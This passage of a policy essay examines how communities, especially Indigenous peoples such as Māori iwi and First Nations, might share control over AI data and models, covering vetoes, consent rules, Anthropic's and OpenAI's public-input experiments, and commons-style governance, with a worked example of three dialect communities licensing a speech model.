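Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) have already applied Indigenous ideas to disability. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, they analysed 90 papers on assistive technology and disabled people's social lives. Many of the papers equated autonomy with doing things without help, but disabled people sometimes preferred help, as long as they could set its terms. Jang and colleagues call the power to make that choice, and to have others uphold it, "relational sovereignty". They took the word "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements and data frameworks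 including OCAP and CARE.

One of Jang and colleagues' examples is a study in which people who stutter helped design features for video calls. A speaker could signal "I'm not done", and a cool-off period would limit how soon fluent speakers could speak again. In their terms, autonomy would give the person who stutters a chance to speak, while sovereignty would mean that the group and the software enforce fair turns. That distinction carries over from Indigenous governance, where a people's choice has little effect unless it binds others.

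Other parts of the original idea don't carry over. OCAP gives rights to a First Nation, whereas relational sovereignty mainly belongs to an individual disabled person. Jang and colleagues offer questions for designers to consider, but don't propose a body that could stop a product's release. Some of their comparisons are also loose. For example, they liken institutional support for people who need rest to OCAP's principle of possession, which for First Nations means physically holding the data.

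Borrowing the language of sovereignty could dilute the original claim. If "sovereignty" comes to mean good user settings, a company can say it respects sovereignty without giving up control over any decisions. Officials could also start treating an iwi as one more user group whose preferences they have to balance.

Jang and colleagues partly anticipate this worry. They say they don't intend "to displace those political claims" and that their work would likely benefit from deeper Indigenous perspectives. They also cite Indigenous disability scholars who had already argued that ideas based on sovereignty describe disabled people's experience better than individualist ones, so outsiders didn't make the connection alone. Still, it would probably be safer to borrow the procedures without the word "sovereignty". A patients' group can ask for a veto over certain uses, a deadlock rule and a right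 to inspect the model without calling itself sovereign.

### Who speaks for a people

Māori spent more than a decade disputing a similar question about who should receive fisheries assets. In 1992 the Crown settled Māori claims to commercial fisheries, and a commission had to work out how to distribute the assets to iwi. Urban Māori organisations argued in court that "iwi" should include them, because many of the people they served had lost contact with their iwi and might get nothing. In 2001 the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that the word meant traditional tribes. Parliament legislated for the distribution in 2004 and included a $20 million trust meant partly for urban Māori.

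In 1998, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Treaty's protection of Māori authority could extend to the community around Waipareira, an urban trust whose members came from many iwi. The same trust later led the partners who collected census forms in Auckland. An AI developer that wanted Māori consent could therefore find that an iwi and an urban trust both had serious claims to give it.

Iwi also disagreed over whether a large population or a long coastline should entitle an iwi to more fishing quota. Parliament could compromise by dividing the quota with a formula that counted both. It is harder to compromise on whether to publish a model's weights, because publishing them makes them available to everyone.

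For some AI decisions, the type of data may indicate who should decide. Iwi have a better claim than an urban health provider to speak for a dialect or a traditional story. The provider knows its patients and could reasonably negotiate over a model trained on their records. Neither should be able to waive a patient's own right to privacy.

The case is harder when an individual wants to share her work. For example, a Māori novelist might license her books to an AI company over her iwi's objections. If the iwi can stop her, a collective right limits what she can do with her own work, but if it can't, the company can bypass the iwi by recruiting its members one at a time. A reasonable compromise would let her license her own writing but not the ancestral stories she retells in it, though people would often disagree about which parts are which.

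Data can also belong to more than one people. An elder descended from two iwi might record an account of a battle between them. Under the Māori Data Governance Model, agencies should have the support of at least one Māori collective with rights in the data they collect, so either iwi could approve the recording. That is practical, but a developer looking for training data could go to whichever iwi was more willing. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but would also let each iwi suppress the other's history. The two iwi could instead require joint consent for training and let either one use the recording to teach its own children.

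### A thousand vetoes

A lake affects the people around it, but a general-purpose model may affect thousands of communities. Suppose each community had a veto over the model's release and a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to it, regardless of what the others did. The chance that all would agree is about 90 per cent with ten communities (0.99<sup>10</sup>) and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand (0.99<sup>1000</sup>).

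Real communities would influence one another, so the true odds could be much better or worse. Each community also has a reason to wait, because once 999 have signed, the last one can demand a large share of the model's value. The vetoes could block improvements too. If a new version fixed the spelling of Cree names, the developer would need a thousand approvals again.

One solution is to limit each community's veto to its own data. A refusal would then remove one set of recordings and leave the model largely intact for everyone else. The developer would have to know whose data it has and keep each community's data separate before training, because removing data afterwards is unreliable. The veto also wouldn't protect a community from harm caused by a model that never used its data.

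A community could also have a veto over deployments in its own institutions. A First Nation that runs a school could keep a chatbot out of it without affecting schools elsewhere. Such a veto is much less helpful when members use the chatbot on their own phones, or when a national bank uses a model to assess everybody's loans.

Neither limit helps with decisions that affect everyone, such as publishing the weights. For those, communities would need a common body and a voting rule. Suppose stopping a release took refusals from 100 of the thousand communities, or 10 per cent. On the earlier assumption, only about ten would refuse, so releases would go ahead. But a people with an unusual objection could never stop a release, even if the harm to it was severe. It seems best to combine a vote on shared matters with a veto for each people over its own recordings and institutions.

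### Companies instead of governments

In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Haida objected to a forestry licence that the province had transferred to the company Weyerhaeuser. Canada's Supreme Court held that the province had a duty to consult the Haida but that the company did not, although a company could still be liable on other grounds, such as breach of contract. If a company that cuts trees on claimed land has no duty to consult, a software company in another country is even less likely to have one.

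Canadian mining companies often sign agreements with Indigenous peoples. These contracts typically promise jobs and payments, and some provide for environmental monitoring. Companies have good reason to sign because the government must consult Indigenous peoples before it approves a mine, and a dispute could cause years of delay. AI developers generally don't need a permit to train a model, so communities can't pressure them in this way.

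A government could create shared decision rights over AI systems by requiring community consent in its own contracts or as a condition of selling certain products. A country of five million people would have to consider whether developers would comply or leave. Developers would find it harder to give up a large market, or several small countries acting together. Communities also have some bargaining power when they hold data that a developer can't get elsewhere, as Te Hiku does.

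Shared decision rights are in one respect easier to justify at a company than in a government. ACT's objection that iwi seats give some citizens extra influence has less force at a company, because the public has no vote over its decisions.

### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have voluntarily asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023, Huang and colleagues from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried drawing up a constitution from the views of 1,002 American adults. They chose a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't include race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it, and they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

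Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B, by how they had voted. The score for a statement *s* was:

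GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. If 90 per cent of group A and 85 per cent of group B agree, the score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The cut-off was effectively 0.723, so the statement would pass. A statement with 95 per cent support in A and 70 per cent in B would score 0.665 and fail, even though a large majority agreed with it.

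The measure protects groups that the software detects, and a small people may not be one of them. Suppose 20 Native American participants all reject a statement, but the software places them in a group of 500 because they vote like its other members on most statements. If 95 per cent of the other 480 agree, support in the group is still 91 per cent. If support in the second group is 95 per cent, the statement scores 0.87 and passes easily.

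The researchers made other decisions that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories tested and did about equally well on language and maths. However, although its principles came from a representative sample, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the spectrum, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

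The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the experiment, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the others were ones it had published in May 2023. The participants could not require Anthropic to adopt any of their principles.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced those principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that it never refers to the public experiment and that Anthropic alone decides what goes into it. He says the company's product arm "ignored the evidence". That overlooks the disability principle in Claude 3, but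 he is right that Anthropic holds the authority. Lawfare left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution would have any real power to amend it.

Even a vote on Anthropic's constitution would not cover every decision. The document applies to the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Abiri also describes how the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The limits Anthropic was defending were in a contract, not the constitution. A community with a seat inside an AI company could have less influence than the company's own government.

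OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and gave reasons.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This probably overstates their agreement with the Model Spec itself, because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences.

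OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of a reasoning model, and sent them through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that models could produce political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to individuals, despite substantial support from participants, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

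OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the refusal. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt isn't considering what could happen if a campaign sent out millions of personalised messages. But the company could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules, which users and customers can't override.

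| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| Method | Wrote and voted on principles | Ranked answers and explained their choices |
| What changed | An experimental model; later, one principle for Claude 3 | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Final decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Both exercises were consultations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls collective alignment a public feedback mechanism, which is fair. Neither company promised to accept the result or to hold back a model if participants objected.

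The methods could still be useful to a community whose power comes from another source. An iwi could use Polis to find out what its members agree on before negotiating with a developer. For communities with little experience of these systems, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching about AI, more time for deliberation, and attention to local language and culture.

### AI as a commons

Some ways of sharing control depend on neither a treaty nor a company's goodwill. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* classifies arrangements in which a defined community runs a shared resource under its own rules. It builds on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations.

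The taxonomy is a grid whose five rows are the resources needed for AI: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests and documentation) and energy. Its eight columns come from Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions. They cover, for example, whether the community has clear membership, whether those affected can change the rules, who monitors compliance, and whether penalties increase with the seriousness of a breach.

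Indigenous data sovereignty is one of ten common types in the taxonomy, which rates it as strong on membership and collective choice but places it only in the data row. The paper mainly argues that control of a single row is fragile because someone else can take the benefits at another. For example, a people that controls its recordings but not the model can lose its influence once training ends. Te Hiku is in a stronger position because it controls both.

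Penalties are the weakest part of most of these arrangements. Hospitals can train a joint model without pooling their patients' records, but if one of them sends corrupted updates, the others can only expel it. A group of language communities would have the same problem. The ratings are the author's judgement, which the paper calls "a map, not a measurement", so they don't show that communities controlling several rows last longer.

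For patients or workers, a commons may be a better model than sovereignty. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and vote on its use. They get their authority by joining and contributing. An iwi might also form a cooperative, but its authority over its language wouldn't depend on that legal form, so it would be a mistake to treat the iwi as just another cooperative.

Ostrom's last principle, organising large systems in layers, partly addresses the problem of a large number of groups each holding a veto. Local groups decide local matters and send representatives to a wider body to decide shared ones. The First Nations health survey already divides approval of its results this way.

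### Three communities and one speech model

Suppose three communities, North, Central and South, speak related dialects. They pooled their recordings under a three-year licence, and a company trained one speech model on them. The model saves each community $60,000 a year in transcription costs. In the second year, the company began selling the service to the police, which the licence didn't forbid. North and Central together earn $20,000 a year from these sales. South objects to the police using its elders' voices, has declined its share, and won't renew the licence unless the sales stop.

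If the rule is that use continues until all three agree on a change, the police keep their access after the licence expires, and South's recordings stay in the model. North and Central have no financial reason to give way. South can withhold new recordings, but that will matter only if the model needs them.

If use must stop until all three agree, the company has to switch the model off. North and Central together lose $10,000 a month in savings, and South loses $5,000. Giving up the police money for another three years would cost North and Central $60,000. They could instead pay $40,000 to retrain the model without South's recordings, but if that takes three months, they also lose $30,000 in savings. Retraining would then cost $70,000, more than giving in, so South will probably get its way.

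The result depends on the technology. If retraining takes only one month, its total cost falls to $50,000, and North and Central would do better to continue without South. If the company had put South's recordings in a removable module, North and Central could continue almost at once. South would get its recordings out, but the police could still use the model on calls made by South's people, probably with more mistakes. A design that makes it easier for a community to leave can therefore reduce its influence over what the others do next.

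The rule that all use stops after a refusal can also harm people who did nothing wrong. A school in North might lose its captions because of a dispute over a police contract. The communities could avoid this by agreeing at the start that a refusal suspends only the disputed use. The police would then lose access when the licence expired, but the school would keep its captions. The communities would also need someone to decide which uses were really in dispute, or South could stop the captions as well by objecting to everything.
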